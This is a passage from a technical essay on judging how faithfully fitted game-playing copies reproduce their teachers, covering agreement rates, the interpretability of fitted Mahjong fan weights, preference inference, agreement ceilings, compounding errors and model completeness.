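| Uncover a check from another piece | About 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Uncover a threat from another piece | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Attack a piece through the king | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
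| Pin a piece against its king | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

The two referees' numbers are on very different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable. All seven rules are worse than random moves by Stockfish's values, but five are better than random moves by Maia's. Krishnan and Martens conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play.

Part of the poor result with Stockfish may come from the formula. A rule can suggest up to three moves, and the formula adds their errors with weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5 instead of averaging them, so three equally bad moves count 2.13 times as much as one. If the random baseline suggests a single move, as the description implies, this puts the rules at a disadvantage. Six of the seven rules have a divergence less than 2.13 times the baseline's. The baseline also includes every position, while each rule's average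 includes only the positions where it applies. A fairer comparison would play random moves in those positions. The later definition avoids the problem with multiple suggestions because its weights are probabilities, which add up to 1.

### Positions that the copy reaches

A test on recorded games leaves out the positions that only the copy would reach, where small errors can compound. One can measure agreement there by letting the copy play and recording the teacher's move in each position it reaches, as DAgger does, but using this data only for testing. Li and colleagues do not report such a test for either of their program teachers.

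The agreement rate can still be misleading. A copy that gives up difficult hands early may reach mostly easy positions and agree with the teacher in nearly all of them. A neural-network teacher may also play erratically in positions unlike those it was trained on.

Another option is to count failures while the copy is in control. Bewley and colleagues did this for their decision trees in simulated traffic, over 100 runs of up to 1,000 time steps each. Even after heavy pruning, the trees averaged only one or two failures (collisions or traffic jams) when they copied one of the two driving programs and three or four when they copied the other. Failures were broadly related to accuracy on held-out data, but medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest ones. Bewley and colleagues suggest that smaller trees may drive more smoothly because they change the vehicle's acceleration less often,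 an effect that accuracy on single decisions would not reveal.

### Playing strength

Li and colleagues publish no results for their Mahjong copies against the teachers or any other opponent. They had the copy of the Botzone program play thousands of games against itself, but only to count the kinds of winning hands before and after they changed a fan weight. The copy's share of the wins in these games doesn't show how strong it is, because it occupied all four seats.

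A copy with 93.47% top-3 agreement could therefore play almost as well as its teacher or much worse. If the disagreements are mostly about the order of useless discards, it could be nearly as strong. But if some involve claiming the wrong tile or discarding the tile an opponent needs to win, it could lose often. Luck has a large effect on Mahjong results, so a fair test would deal the same tiles twice against the same three opponents, with the copy playing the first time and the teacher taking its seat the second.

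The chess copy of Falcon, by contrast, has good match results but no published agreement rate. Match results cannot replace an agreement rate. Stockfish, for example, would easily beat players rated 1100 but predicts their moves much less accurately than Maia does.

A win rate also means little without a description of the opponent. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 write all the weights of several game-playing neural networks from the rules, with no training on games. The networks choose moves without searching ahead. Two of them played on standard boards. One played Connect Four, where players drop pieces into columns to make a line of four, and the other played Othello, where players capture lines of enemy pieces by enclosing them at both ends.

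| Game | Wins against random moves | Wins against a searching program |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 99.5–99.8% | 0 of 800 |
| Othello | 86.3–87.5% | 0 of 800 |

The searching programs looked only four moves ahead in Connect Four and three in Othello, counting moves by both sides. Garrido Merchán notes that searching four moves ahead makes a weak Connect Four player. Both networks still lost all 1,600 games against these programs, though someone who saw only the first column of results might think the networks were strong. Beating random players would likewise prove very little about a Mahjong copy. Its teacher and the earlier hand-written programs would be much better opponents.

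The same study shows how the choice of test positions can mislead. In the chess endgame of king and queen against king, another network gave checkmate in all 2,448 positions where it could do so in one move. Across all positions where it was to move, 39.06% of its moves brought checkmate closer. It won 9.13% of 3,000 complete games against an opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network. With a rook instead of a queen, the three figures were 84.9%, 6.99% and 0.57%. A copy tested only on obvious moves could give a similarly misleading result, although these networks are not copies of a teacher.

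### Rare blunders

A copy with high overall agreement may still fail to reproduce its teacher's worst mistakes, because those mistakes are too rare to affect the average much. If the teacher blunders in 100 of 10,000 test positions, a copy that reproduces every blunder has an overall agreement only one percentage point higher than an otherwise identical copy that reproduces none.

A proper test uses a strong referee to find the teacher's blunders in games not used for fitting. It then measures how often the copy makes the same move in those positions and how often the copy blunders where the teacher did not. Both rates are necessary because a copy that plays badly in general will repeat some of the teacher's blunders by chance. A copy of a different player of similar strength would be a useful baseline.

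Data for such a test already exist for chess. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a single model for players of different strengths, includes a test set of 450,000 positions with Stockfish evaluations for measuring move quality. Researchers could use it to calculate agreement separately for good moves, small mistakes and blunders. Mahjong needs another way to judge moves. The outcome of one game is not reliable enough, because a sensible discard may happen to complete an opponent's hidden hand and a terrible one may do no harm.

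Whether the copy reproduces a blunder probably depends on what caused it. If a player aims for Seven Pairs too often, a large fan weight can reproduce many of the resulting mistakes. A fault that appears only with one unusual combination of tiles is more like the blackjack teacher's hit on 19. Fitting is unlikely to match it by changing parameters that affect thousands of other positions, so the copy may play sensibly where the teacher fails.

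In small games, testers can check every position. Garrido Merchán did this for six of the ten networks, in games with up to 104,399 positions to check. This is impossible in Mahjong, and random samples can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one position in 5,000, a random sample of 5,000 positions has a 37% chance of missing it. A more direct experiment would be to add a known fault to a program such as the Seven Pairs player, fit a new copy to its games, and test the copy on positions designed to trigger the fault.

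## Whether the parameters mean what their names say

A copy can match its teacher closely even if the names of its parameters are misleading. Li and colleagues named the Mahjong template's weights before fitting them, so a name such as "fan preference" describes what they intended the number to measure. They ran three tests to check whether the fitted weights match their names. In the first, they knew the teacher's preferences in advance; in the second, they compared two teachers whose preferences they didn't know; and in the third, they changed a weight and watched the copy play.

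To compare players, they put the weights on a common scale:

reported weight = 100 × (w − smallest w) / (the sum of w − smallest w over all the weights)

The 80 reported fan weights add up to 100, so they average 1.25. Each is a share of the total, so a fan's reported weight can fall just because another fan's weight is higher.

### A teacher that seeks only Seven Pairs

The teacher in the first test is the Seven Pairs program that Li and colleagues wrote themselves. The first version of the paper gives the three largest fan weights in its copy, with the same weights in the copy of the Botzone program for comparison:

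| Fan | Copy of the Seven Pairs program | Copy of the Botzone program |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Pairs | 56.19 | 3.59 |
| Pure Terminal Chows | 7.42 | 1.99 |
| Four Pure Shifted Pungs | 4.10 | 0.42 |

The fitting found the right preference from the moves alone. But the weights of the other two fans also stand out, even though the teacher never considers them, probably because these fans call for tiles similar to those in Seven Pairs. Pure Terminal Chows consists of two 1-2-3 chows, two 7-8-9 chows and a pair of fives, all in one suit, and those 14 tiles also make seven pairs. Four Pure Shifted Pungs needs four pungs with consecutive numbers, and a player who collects pairs is on the way to pungs. Li and colleagues also point out the similarity and add that the copy tends to approach these hands during play, although it ends with Seven Pairs in 100% of its games.

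The teacher does not try to make Four Pure Shifted Pungs, but a reader who didn't know this might conclude from the last row that it favors that hand about ten times as much as the Botzone program does. A large weight can therefore mean that the player is aiming for a fan, or only that it is aiming for something that looks like it.

The tile weights also follow the teacher's fixed discard order closely, with only three exceptions among the 34 tiles. A random arrangement would put about half of all neighbouring tiles in the wrong order. The first three tiles are the white, green and red dragons, with weights of 1.41, 1.13 and 1.07. Only the order of these numbers corresponds to anything in the teacher. The teacher uses its list to break ties, so it has no equivalent of the larger gap between the white and green dragons.

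This is the best of the three tests because the fitting could have failed it. But it is also an easy test, since the teacher has a single, overwhelming preference and most players differ from each other much less.

### The Botzone program and the human

For the other two teachers, Li and colleagues counted how often each major fan appeared in the winning hands and compared the counts with the fitted weights. There are 56 major fans, the valuable ones that most winning hands are built around. The table below lists those whose frequency differed between the two teachers by at least one percentage point. All differences are the Botzone program's figure minus the human's.

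| Fan | Difference in frequency (percentage points) | Difference in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed Shifted Chows | 5.08 | 0.31 |
| All Types | 2.60 | 0.27 |
| Mixed Triple Chow | 2.09 | 0.63 |
| Mixed Straight | 1.94 | 0.65 |
| Fully Concealed Hand | 1.83 | −0.55 |
| Pure Straight | 1.30 | 0.45 |
| Half Flush | 1.04 | 0.27 |
| Melded Hand | −8.25 | −1.24 |

Counting winning hands is a sensible check because it doesn't depend on the template. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) advises psychologists to look for an effect in such simple statistics before they trust a fitted model. The two differences have the same sign for seven of the eight fans. If the signs were independent coin tosses, at least seven would match about 3.5% of the time.

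The sizes of the differences are much less convincing. Mixed Shifted Chows has the largest positive difference in frequency, but its difference in weight is less than half that of Mixed Straight. The correlation between the two differences is 0.79 across all eight fans, but drops to 0.03 without Melded Hand. The table therefore supports interpreting the direction of a difference, but not its size. Li and colleagues also report that the Botzone copy has much higher weights than the human's copy for Thirteen Orphans, Seven Pairs, and Lesser Honors and Knitted Tiles. None of these fans is in the table, so their frequencies differed by less than one point.

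Li and colleagues don't explain the exception, Fully Concealed Hand. A player earns this fan by winning without claiming any discards, so it depends on how the player got the tiles, not on which tiles they are. The template handles such a fan badly because its value formula counts every chance to claim a missing tile in the hand's favour, although any claim would lose the fan. The weight may partly compensate for this.

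Melded Hand is the opposite, a hand built entirely from other players' discards. The Botzone program played against itself, while the human played against people on a website. If those people were more careless with their discards, the human would complete more Melded Hands than the program even with the same preferences. Both columns of the table could then differ because of the opponents.

### Multiplying one weight by ten

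In the third test, Li and colleagues multiplied the weight for All Types by ten in the copy of the Botzone program. All Types is a hand with a set or pair from each of the three suits, the winds and the dragons. Over roughly 8,000 games of self-play, its share of winning hands rose from 2.59% to 5.76%. The share of every other major fan changed by less than one percentage point.

With thousands of games, chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. Li and colleagues label the unedited player with the symbol they otherwise use for the teacher, but they presumably mean the copy. If they did compare the edited copy with the teacher, imperfect copying could explain some of the difference.

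Raising the weight of All Types tenfold only about doubled its frequency. Li and colleagues attribute this to the luck of the deal and the draw, but the formula also limits the effect. It adds up the weights of all the fans in a hand, so if All Types had a weight of 1 and the hand's other fans had 2 between them, the sum would rise from 3 to 12, a factor of four. That is too little to make up for an additional missing tile, so the change mostly affects choices between hands that are missing the same number of tiles.

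The test shows that a person can steer the copy by changing the weight, with few side effects. Li and colleagues also say it confirms that the learned values "capture genuine strategic inclinations", but it doesn't, because they changed only the copy and not the teacher. The frequency would probably have risen even if the original weight had been badly wrong, because multiplying any positive weight by ten makes the program favor All Types hands more.

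An experiment on the teacher would be more informative. Someone could train the Botzone program further with a bonus for All Types, fit a new copy to its games, and see whether the copy's weight for All Types rises while its other weights stay about the same.

### Different preferences, identical moves

Even if a model fits perfectly, its parameters may not be what statisticians call identified. A parameter is identified if changing its value would change the behaviour the model predicts. If two values lead to exactly the same predictions, no number of recorded games can show which is right.

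The fan weights have this problem by design, since Li and colleagues let each one combine a fan's difficulty with the player's liking for it. A harder fan should get a lower weight, so it is easier to think of the weight as ease multiplied by liking. Here are two players with the same weights for Seven Pairs and All Pungs:

```
Player 1:   Seven Pairs  0.2 × 10  = 2     All Pungs  0.5  × 2 = 1
Player 2:   Seven Pairs  0.8 × 2.5 = 2     All Pungs  0.25 × 4 = 1
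```

The first number in each product is the ease and the second is the liking. Player 1 likes Seven Pairs five times as much as All Pungs, while Player 2 prefers All Pungs. The program uses only the products, so it makes the same move for both players in every position.

The ambiguity affects predictions of moves only when the conditions change. If a new rule made both fans equally easy, at 0.5, Player 1's weights would become 5 and 1, and Player 2's would become 1.25 and 2, so the two players would aim for different hands.

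This is why the weights are meant only for comparing players on the same fan. Comparing 56.19 with 7.42 in the Seven Pairs copy is weak evidence because the two weights are for different fans. The Botzone copy's 3.59 is a better comparison for 56.19 because it is for the same fan.

The reasoning is that a fan's ease is the same for everyone and so cancels out. This is true of the ratio between two players' weights, but the paper's table gives differences. If two players' likings are 4 and 2, an ease of 0.5 gives weights of 2 and 1, while an ease of 0.1 gives 0.4 and 0.2. The ratio is 2 in both cases, but the difference is 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The same gap in liking therefore looks five times as large for the easier fan, which could be one reason why the differences in weight follow the frequencies so poorly. Converting the weights to the common scale also changes their ratios,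 because it subtracts each player's smallest weight.

Ease probably also varies from player to player, because it depends on what the opponents discard and on the player's own skill. The Botzone program and the human differed in both respects.

### Two meanings for the same twelve weights

A good fit reveals little about what a parameter means. Li and colleagues, for example, changed the meaning of the availability weights between the two versions of their paper. In the first version, the factor *a* adjusts the chance of claiming a tile, and they describe the twelve weights behind it as the player's optimism about forming melds. In the journal version of November 2025, the factor adjusts the chance of drawing a tile, and they say the weights approximate the probability that other players hold the tile.

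The copy of the Botzone program does well with either formula, even though optimism is a trait of the player and a tile's location is a fact about the game. Its top-3 agreement rose only from 92.75% to 93.47%, about 7 more matches per 1,000 counted decisions.

The formulas are closer than the descriptions suggest. Both start from the tile's share of the unseen tiles and multiply it as follows:

| The missing tile would complete | First version | Journal version |
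|---|---|---|
| Neither a pung nor a chow | 1 | a |
| A chow | 1 + a | a + 1 |
| A pung | 1 + 3a | a + 3 |

The two formulas are identical for a tile that would complete a chow. If a is 0.5, both multiply the tile's share by 1.5, whether the extra 0.5 stands for a hopeful player or for tiles left in the wall. The formulas differ only for other tiles, where the second fits the data slightly better.

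That is some reason to prefer the new formula, but it doesn't confirm the new name, which seems backwards. If opponents probably hold a tile, the player is less likely to draw it, but in the formula a larger factor makes the draw more likely. The factor would be better described as the chance that opponents don't hold the tile, although it isn't strictly a probability because it can exceed 1.

Li and colleagues raise a related doubt, that treating opponents' discards as random could inflate the learned value of hands that depend on claims. They reply that a learned model of discards gives almost the same agreement, which suggests to them that other parameters, such as the fan weights, absorb much of the bias. This is reassuring about the copy's accuracy, but it makes the fan weights harder to read as preferences, because they would also contain corrections for the template's mistakes about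 opponents.

The agreement rates for the Seven Pairs program and the human are identical in both versions, and so are the All Types frequencies. Li and colleagues presumably carried these results over from the first template, so their tests of the fan weights may predate the change in the other twelve.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem goes far beyond Mahjong. They consider an observer who tries to work out what an agent wants by watching it. They split the agent into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy.

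Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, provided that the planner can be anything. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy. Applied to a strong Mahjong player, this means that the following explanations all fit the record equally well:

- The player wants to win and plans well.
- The player wants nothing and makes these moves regardless.
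- The player wants only to make these particular moves, and does so.
- The player wants to lose and always chooses the option that is worst for that goal.

More games would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of the paper arguing that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that reproduce the policy can be used to compute the policy, and a few more lines of code turn it into the second or third explanation above, so neither of these can be much longer than the shortest explanation. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify exactly where and how the agent falls short of its goals. They support this last claim with informal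 arguments and call it a conjecture.

The fourth explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes very little code and leaves the policy unchanged. In the Mahjong template, for example, suppose someone reverses the sign of every fan weight and has the program choose the option with the lowest score instead of the highest. The option that used to have the highest score now has the lowest, so the program makes the same moves, even though its weights now describe a player who dislikes every winning hand.

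Nobody would take that description seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people routinely judge each other's preferences and often reach the same conclusions. But they say these judgments rely on shared assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which people did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and argue that any method for inferring preferences needs some.

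### Testing whether fitting recovers known values

Psychologists who fit models to people's choices have a standard check for part of this problem, called parameter recovery. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes it in four steps:

1. Fit the model to real people's responses.
2. Use the fitted parameters to simulate new responses.
3. Fit the model again, this time to the simulated responses.
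4. Compare the new parameters with those that produced the simulation.

Researchers can measure how far the fitted values are from the true ones because they know which values generated the data. Many studies draw the true values at random instead of taking them from real people. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* simulated 200 agents with widely varied parameters and found high correlations between the true and recovered values. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 for two parameters of its best model.

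The amount of data can affect how well each parameter is recovered. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, all six parameters had correlations above 0.97 when each simulated participant made 25,000 choices. With 200 choices, one fell to 0.85, while the rest were above 0.98. Similarly, the weight of a fan that rarely appears in the Mahjong record might be recovered poorly even if the weights of common fans are recovered well.

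But more data doesn't always help. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* tried to recover the average and spread of the values people place on different items. It recovered the average well, but not the spread. Removing all noise from the simulated responses further improved recovery of the average, but recovery of the spread remained modest. The paper attributes the modest recovery to a model with more parameters than the task can determine.

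A recovery test would be fairly easy to run for the Mahjong template, although Li and colleagues don't report one. They already ran the program with random parameters to check the conversion, so they would only need to let such programs play, fit new copies to the games, and compare the fitted weights with the originals. Comparing the weights from the three training runs for each teacher would take almost no extra work, and would show which weights differ too widely between equally accurate runs to be worth interpreting.

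Recovery tests use data that the template itself produced, so they can't show that a real teacher works like the template. Even a test that recovered every fan weight perfectly would recover only the product of ease and liking.

Fitted values that make no sense can be another warning. Wilson and Collins note that they may mean the model is missing something important. A negative fan weight would be an example, but the penalty that discourages negative weights during fitting may hide the warning.

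### How restrictions and known teachers help

The template has a good defence against Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Their first theorem allows any planner, whereas the template allows only one kind, which always works towards winning hands. This rules out players who want to lose and players who want nothing. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Li and colleagues made normative assumptions when they wrote the program. These are reasonable for Mahjong, where most players want to win. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest.

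The fit also provides some support for the assumptions, because a player who discarded tiles with no winning hand in mind would be hard to match with such a program, whatever its weights. The remaining ambiguities are limited, and people can list most of them: a weight may mix how easy a fan is to make with how much the player likes it, fans that need similar tiles may be hard to tell apart, and the weights may absorb errors in the template. However, a wrong assumption can produce precise-looking numbers with no sign of a problem.

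Teachers with known preferences can reveal such errors, as the Seven Pairs program did with the misleading weight on Four Pure Shifted Pungs. One extreme teacher is not enough, but more are easy to write. A useful set would include programs with several moderate preferences, such as two that are identical except that one values Half Flush twice as much as the other. Their fitted weights should then differ mainly for that fan, by a factor of about two.

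Another test would keep the teacher fixed and change its opponents. The teacher could play several thousand games against cautious players and several thousand against careless ones, with a separate copy fitted to each set of games. The teacher's preferences would be the same in both sets, so any consistent difference in the weight for Melded Hand would have to come from the opponents.

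## What a fixed template cannot express

Even with perfectly fitted parameters, the program may still disagree with its teacher. It may not receive a fact that the teacher uses, and no parameter setting can make up for that. Or it may receive the fact but have no formula that uses it as the teacher does.

### Positions with the same inputs

Suppose a blackjack program takes the player's sum and the dealer's card as input, but not whether the player has a usable ace. With 18 against a dealer's 10, the optimal strategy is to stick without a usable ace and hit with one. The program has to make the same move in both cases. If 80% of the recorded hands of this kind have no usable ace, the program does best by always sticking, which matches the teacher on 80% of them.

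The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any program. Put two positions in the same group if the program receives identical inputs in both. Let P(g) be the share of test positions in group g, and let q(m, g) be the share of positions in that group where the teacher makes move m. The program makes one move throughout the group, so its agreement there is the q of that move, which cannot exceed the largest q in the group. Adding up the groups gives:

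agreement ≤ the sum over all groups of P(g) × the largest q(m, g)

This argument doesn't depend on the parameters, so with the same inputs, the ceiling is the same for 126 parameters as for 34 million. Choosing at random within a group doesn't raise the ceiling, because the expected agreement is then an average of several q's. An extra input splits some groups in two, which can raise the ceiling but never lower it, because the program could still make the same move in both parts.

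In Mahjong, the template leaves out information about the opponents. Li and colleagues note that players also consider what others have discarded, but their template keeps only the number of unseen copies of each tile. If the player's own tiles, the unseen tiles and the length of the game are the same, the program receives the same inputs whether three face-up melds belong to one opponent or are split among three. Yet an opponent with three melds needs only one more and a pair, and a careful teacher would avoid discarding a tile that might complete that hand.

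In an invented example, the teacher discards the tile its plan needs least, unless an opponent looks close to winning, in which case it discards a safer one instead. Within each stage of the game, every group contains the same share of threatening positions.

| Stage | Share of test positions | Threatening positions in each group | Best possible agreement | Contribution to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
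| Early | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50 points |
| Middle | 30% | 10% | 90% | 27 points |
| Late | 20% | 40% | 60% | 12 points |

A copy can agree with the agent at most 89% of the time, and a copy that reaches this limit never defends. It disagrees with the agent only in the threatening positions, where a wrong discard can end the game. If threats made up 60% of the late positions and the safe tile were the same throughout each group, the best copy would instead play safe late in the game even when nobody was close to winning.

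Top-3 agreement could hide the problem completely, because its ceiling counts the three largest shares in each group instead of only the largest. If the teacher only chooses between two tiles in a group, a program that ranks both among its top three scores 100% on that group. The Botzone program could therefore miss much of the teacher's defensive play despite its 93.47% top-3 agreement.

### Inputs that the formulas cannot fully use

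The Mahjong program receives the length of the game but uses it only in the factor a, so the fan weights are the same on every turn.

Suppose that a teacher prefers Half Flush to All Types early in the game and reverses that preference later, perhaps because opponents have noticed that someone is collecting a single suit. Take the positions where the choice is between these two hands, and where both lack two equally available tiles. The chances cancel out, which leaves:

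V(Half Flush) / V(All Types) = w(Half Flush) / w(All Types)

This ignores any other fans in the two hands. The ratio never changes, so the copy always prefers the same hand. If 60% of these choices come early, the copy agrees with the agent on at most 60% of them. A program with the same inputs but a different weight for each half of the game could match the agent on all of them, so the information ceiling is 100% and the missing 40 points come entirely from the form of the calculation.

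Another parameter can sometimes imitate such a change. A tile needed for Seven Pairs usually completes neither a pung nor a chow, so the formula multiplies its share of the unseen tiles by a, whereas the multiplier for the third tile of a pung is a + 3. If a falls from 1 to 0.2 as the game goes on, the pung multiplier falls only from 4 to 3.2. Seven Pairs then loses value relative to All Pungs by a factor of four for each missing tile, even though neither fan weight has changed. But the lower a also reduces the value of every other hand that depends on drawing tiles. If the teacher's preference weakened only for Seven Pairs, the copy would reproduce that change but undervalue those other hands.

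Li and colleagues acknowledge that the template may not fully capture strategies outside its search for winning hands and its linear parameters, such as complex non-linear evaluations and long-term deception. For example, a player might discard a useful bamboo tile to keep opponents from guessing that the player is collecting bamboos. The template doesn't represent opponents' beliefs, so the copy could make that discard only for some other reason.

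Replacing the random model of opponents' discards with a learned one hardly changed the agreement, but the learned model used only local features such as game length and the number of unseen tiles. It had no record of what each opponent had discarded, so it couldn't detect that one of them was holding back dragons. The experiment therefore tests a better formula for the same inputs and doesn't show how much the discard history would add.

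A fixed weight can correct the random model's error only on average, even if the fan weights absorb much of that error, as Li and colleagues suggest. Suppose a player's real chance of claiming a dragon is 90% of the formula's estimate early in the game and 30% of it late in the game. Lowering the weight of dragon pungs to 60% of its proper value would then undervalue those hands by a third early on and overvalue them by a factor of two later.

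### What fitting does when no setting matches

When no setting matches the teacher, fitting has to settle on a compromise, which may be far from the best one available. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this problem for behaviour cloning with the cross-entropy loss, the method used for the Mahjong copies. They compare the copy and the teacher over whole games. Their measure, the squared Hellinger distance, is 0 if both produce every possible game with the same probability, and 2 if they never produce the same game. The guarantees have this form:

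distance of the fitted copy ≤ C × distance of the best setting + sampling error

If C were 1, fitting would find the best compromise, given enough games.

When some setting matches the teacher exactly, the best distance is 0 and only the sampling error remains. For a template with a finite number of settings, the sampling error is at most 2 × ln(number of settings / δ) / number of games, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For the blackjack template, which has 11^20 settings, 10,000 games and a δ of 5% give a distance of at most about 0.01. This bound doesn't depend on the length of a game. It is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound, which takes the error rate per move as given, whereas here the error shrinks towards zero as the number of games grows.

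When no setting matches, C can grow in proportion to the length of the game. Simple error rates show why. Suppose games last 20 moves and the template has only two settings:

| | Wrong moves | Games with at least one wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A: perfect in 99% of games, always wrong in the rest | 1% | 1% |
| Setting B: a 0.8% chance of a mistake on every move | 0.8% | 15% |

Setting B scores better on individual moves, but setting A reproduces far more whole games. Behaviour cloning adds up the losses of individual moves, so it can select a setting like B.

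Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants, C is at most H × log W / δ for this kind of cloning. H is the number of moves, and W is an upper limit on the ratio of the teacher's probability for a move to the template's. If the template gives zero probability to a move that the teacher makes, W is infinite and the bound no longer limits C. A lapse rate, such as the one in the four-in-a-row template, prevents this by giving every legal move some probability.

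Two changes avoid some of these factors, though neither removes H. The first is to fit several copies of the template to separate parts of the record and choose between them by comparing the probabilities they give to whole held-out games, which removes the division by δ. The second is possible only if the teacher's own probabilities are available. Mixing a small share of them into the template's during fitting replaces log W with a term that grows only slowly with the length and number of games.

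A different method removes H by comparing every setting with every rival on the probabilities of whole games. C is then a constant, however long the games are. Rohatgi and colleagues consider the method impractical for large sets of policies, but it takes little compute when there are only a few candidates. They use it to choose between the separately fitted copies. It could also be used to choose between the three training runs for each Mahjong teacher, instead of the accuracy of single moves.

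They also prove that, in the worst case, C grows at least in proportion to H for any method that fits one move at a time, even for some methods that query the teacher during training. Their proof uses a set of policies that make separate choices at each step of the game, and the best policy in the set is almost perfect. The Mahjong template uses the same 126 parameters on every turn, so this result doesn't show that its fit is poor. The upper bound doesn't tell us much about the template either, because if the best setting already produces games quite different from the teacher's, multiplying that distance by 20 gives a number too large to rule anything out.

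### Using a neural network as a yardstick

Calculating the agreement ceiling directly requires many recorded moves for each group of positions, but most Mahjong positions occur only once. When a group has only one recorded move, that move's share is 100%, so the formula gives a ceiling of 100% for any teacher. A flexible neural network can give a better estimate because it also learns from similar positions. If it predicts the teacher's moves better than the template does from the same inputs, the template must be missing some pattern in those moves.

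In 2023, some of the researchers behind the four-in-a-row template tried this with data from the mobile game. They had about 10.9 million games by 1.2 million users, and used 90% of the games for training and 5% for testing. The network received only the positions of both players' pieces and gave a probability for each empty square. The researchers trained 25 networks, with 5 to 80 layers and 200 to 4,000 units per layer, and stopped when larger ones no longer predicted noticeably better. They also refitted the template to the same training games, with one set of parameters for all users.

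| | Moves predicted correctly | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 34.88% | 2.17 |
| Best network | 41.71% | 1.87 |

Neither program received any information about the player, so both had to give the same prediction for a beginner and an expert facing the same board. The network's performance therefore estimates how good predictions from the board alone can be. A network that also received the player's rating might do better.

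The difference shows that something is missing, but not what. The obvious next step is to look at the template's wrong predictions, but there were 2.7 million of them in the test games. Many were simply human slips that no program could have predicted. The researchers instead looked for positions where the template and the network disagreed most, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = the sum over all moves of p × ln(p/q)

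Here p is the network's probability for a move and q is the template's. Suppose the network gives a blocking move 80% and the template gives it 5%. If we treat all the other moves as one, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.95), or about 1.9. If a player makes a move to which both the network and the template gave a low probability, the template's loss is high but the divergence can be close to zero. Sorting by divergence therefore puts the template's predictable mistakes at the top of the list.

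The researchers inspected these positions by hand and made three changes, each on top of the last:

- **A bias for the opening move.** Users often started in a corner, especially the upper left, although this has no strategic benefit. Extra weights for the corners improved the predictions slightly.
- **A weight for immediate threats.** The template often failed to block an opponent who was about to win. Attacking moves elsewhere scored so highly that the program pruned the block before exploring it. Users seldom made this mistake. A new weight for such threats kept the blocking move in the search.
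- **Patterns that can no longer win.** Users sometimes seemed to build or block three in a row at the edge of the board, where there was no room for a fourth piece. Adding these patterns corrected the positions that had suggested the change, but made the overall predictions slightly worse than before.

The program fails to block because the template's form is too limited. The template already had the whole board as input and a weight for three in a row, but no setting of its parameters got the attacks, the threats and the pruning right at the same time.

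The version with the first two changes predicted best. Its average loss was 0.031 lower than the original template's, which is only about a tenth of the 0.30 gap between the original template and the network. The method found a fault in a model that had already beaten 22 alternatives, but most of what the network had learned remained unexplained.

### Completeness

Economists have a measure for how much of such a gap a model closes. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define it as:

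completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing at random. The best achievable error is the error the ideal rule would make with the same inputs. If error is the share of wrong predictions, the best achievable error is 100% minus the agreement ceiling.

A model can look poor and still be almost complete, meaning that it predicts nearly as well as its inputs allow, because people are partly unpredictable. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people value lotteries was often well off in its predictions but 95% complete, so a better formula could gain very little without new inputs. The best model they tested of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24% complete, so a better formula could gain a lot. They estimated the best achievable error with a lookup table that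 stores the best prediction for each combination of inputs. The same method would work for the 200 positions in blackjack.

For four-in-a-row, we can roughly estimate completeness by using the network in place of the lookup table. Users made 7.6 moves per game on average, so about 29 squares were empty at a typical move, and a random guess has a loss of about ln 29, or 3.37. The original template's completeness is then (3.37 − 2.17) / (3.37 − 1.87), or 80%. The first two changes raise it to 82%.

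Completeness depends heavily on the baseline. The first Mahjong copy matched 71.95% of the Botzone program's moves, and a large network matched 75.31%. Discarding at random from twelve different tiles would match about 8%, and against that baseline the copy is 95% complete. If the template matched 60% with arbitrary parameters, using that as the baseline would reduce completeness to 78%. The lower figure would better show how well the fitted parameters capture this particular teacher.

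Completeness also depends on which inputs the ideal rule may use. If it may use the opponents' discard histories, the best achievable error can fall, which makes the same template less complete. Researchers could separate missing information from limits of form by training one network on exactly the template's inputs and another on everything the player can observe. If the template matched 72% of moves and the networks matched 74% and 80%, about 2 points of the shortfall would come from the form of the calculation and 6 from missing information, so new inputs would be more useful than new formulas.

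A template that can imitate anything will always be complete, so high completeness means more if the template rules a lot out. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits artificial rules. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes these rules as drawn from a uniform distribution over a chosen set.

The blackjack template does well on both. If a coin toss had fixed a teacher's move, hit or stick, in each of the 200 positions, the best thresholds would match about 71% of its moves on average. Guessing would match 50%, so the template closes about 42% of the gap between guessing and a perfect match for these teachers, and all of it for the optimal strategy.

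### Errors in the yardstick

A neural network can also fall short of the ceiling if it is too small or has too few games to learn from. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that an algorithm of this kind gives only a lower bound on the best achievable performance. If the true four-in-a-row ceiling were a loss of 1.70 instead of 1.87, the original template would be 72% complete instead of 80%.

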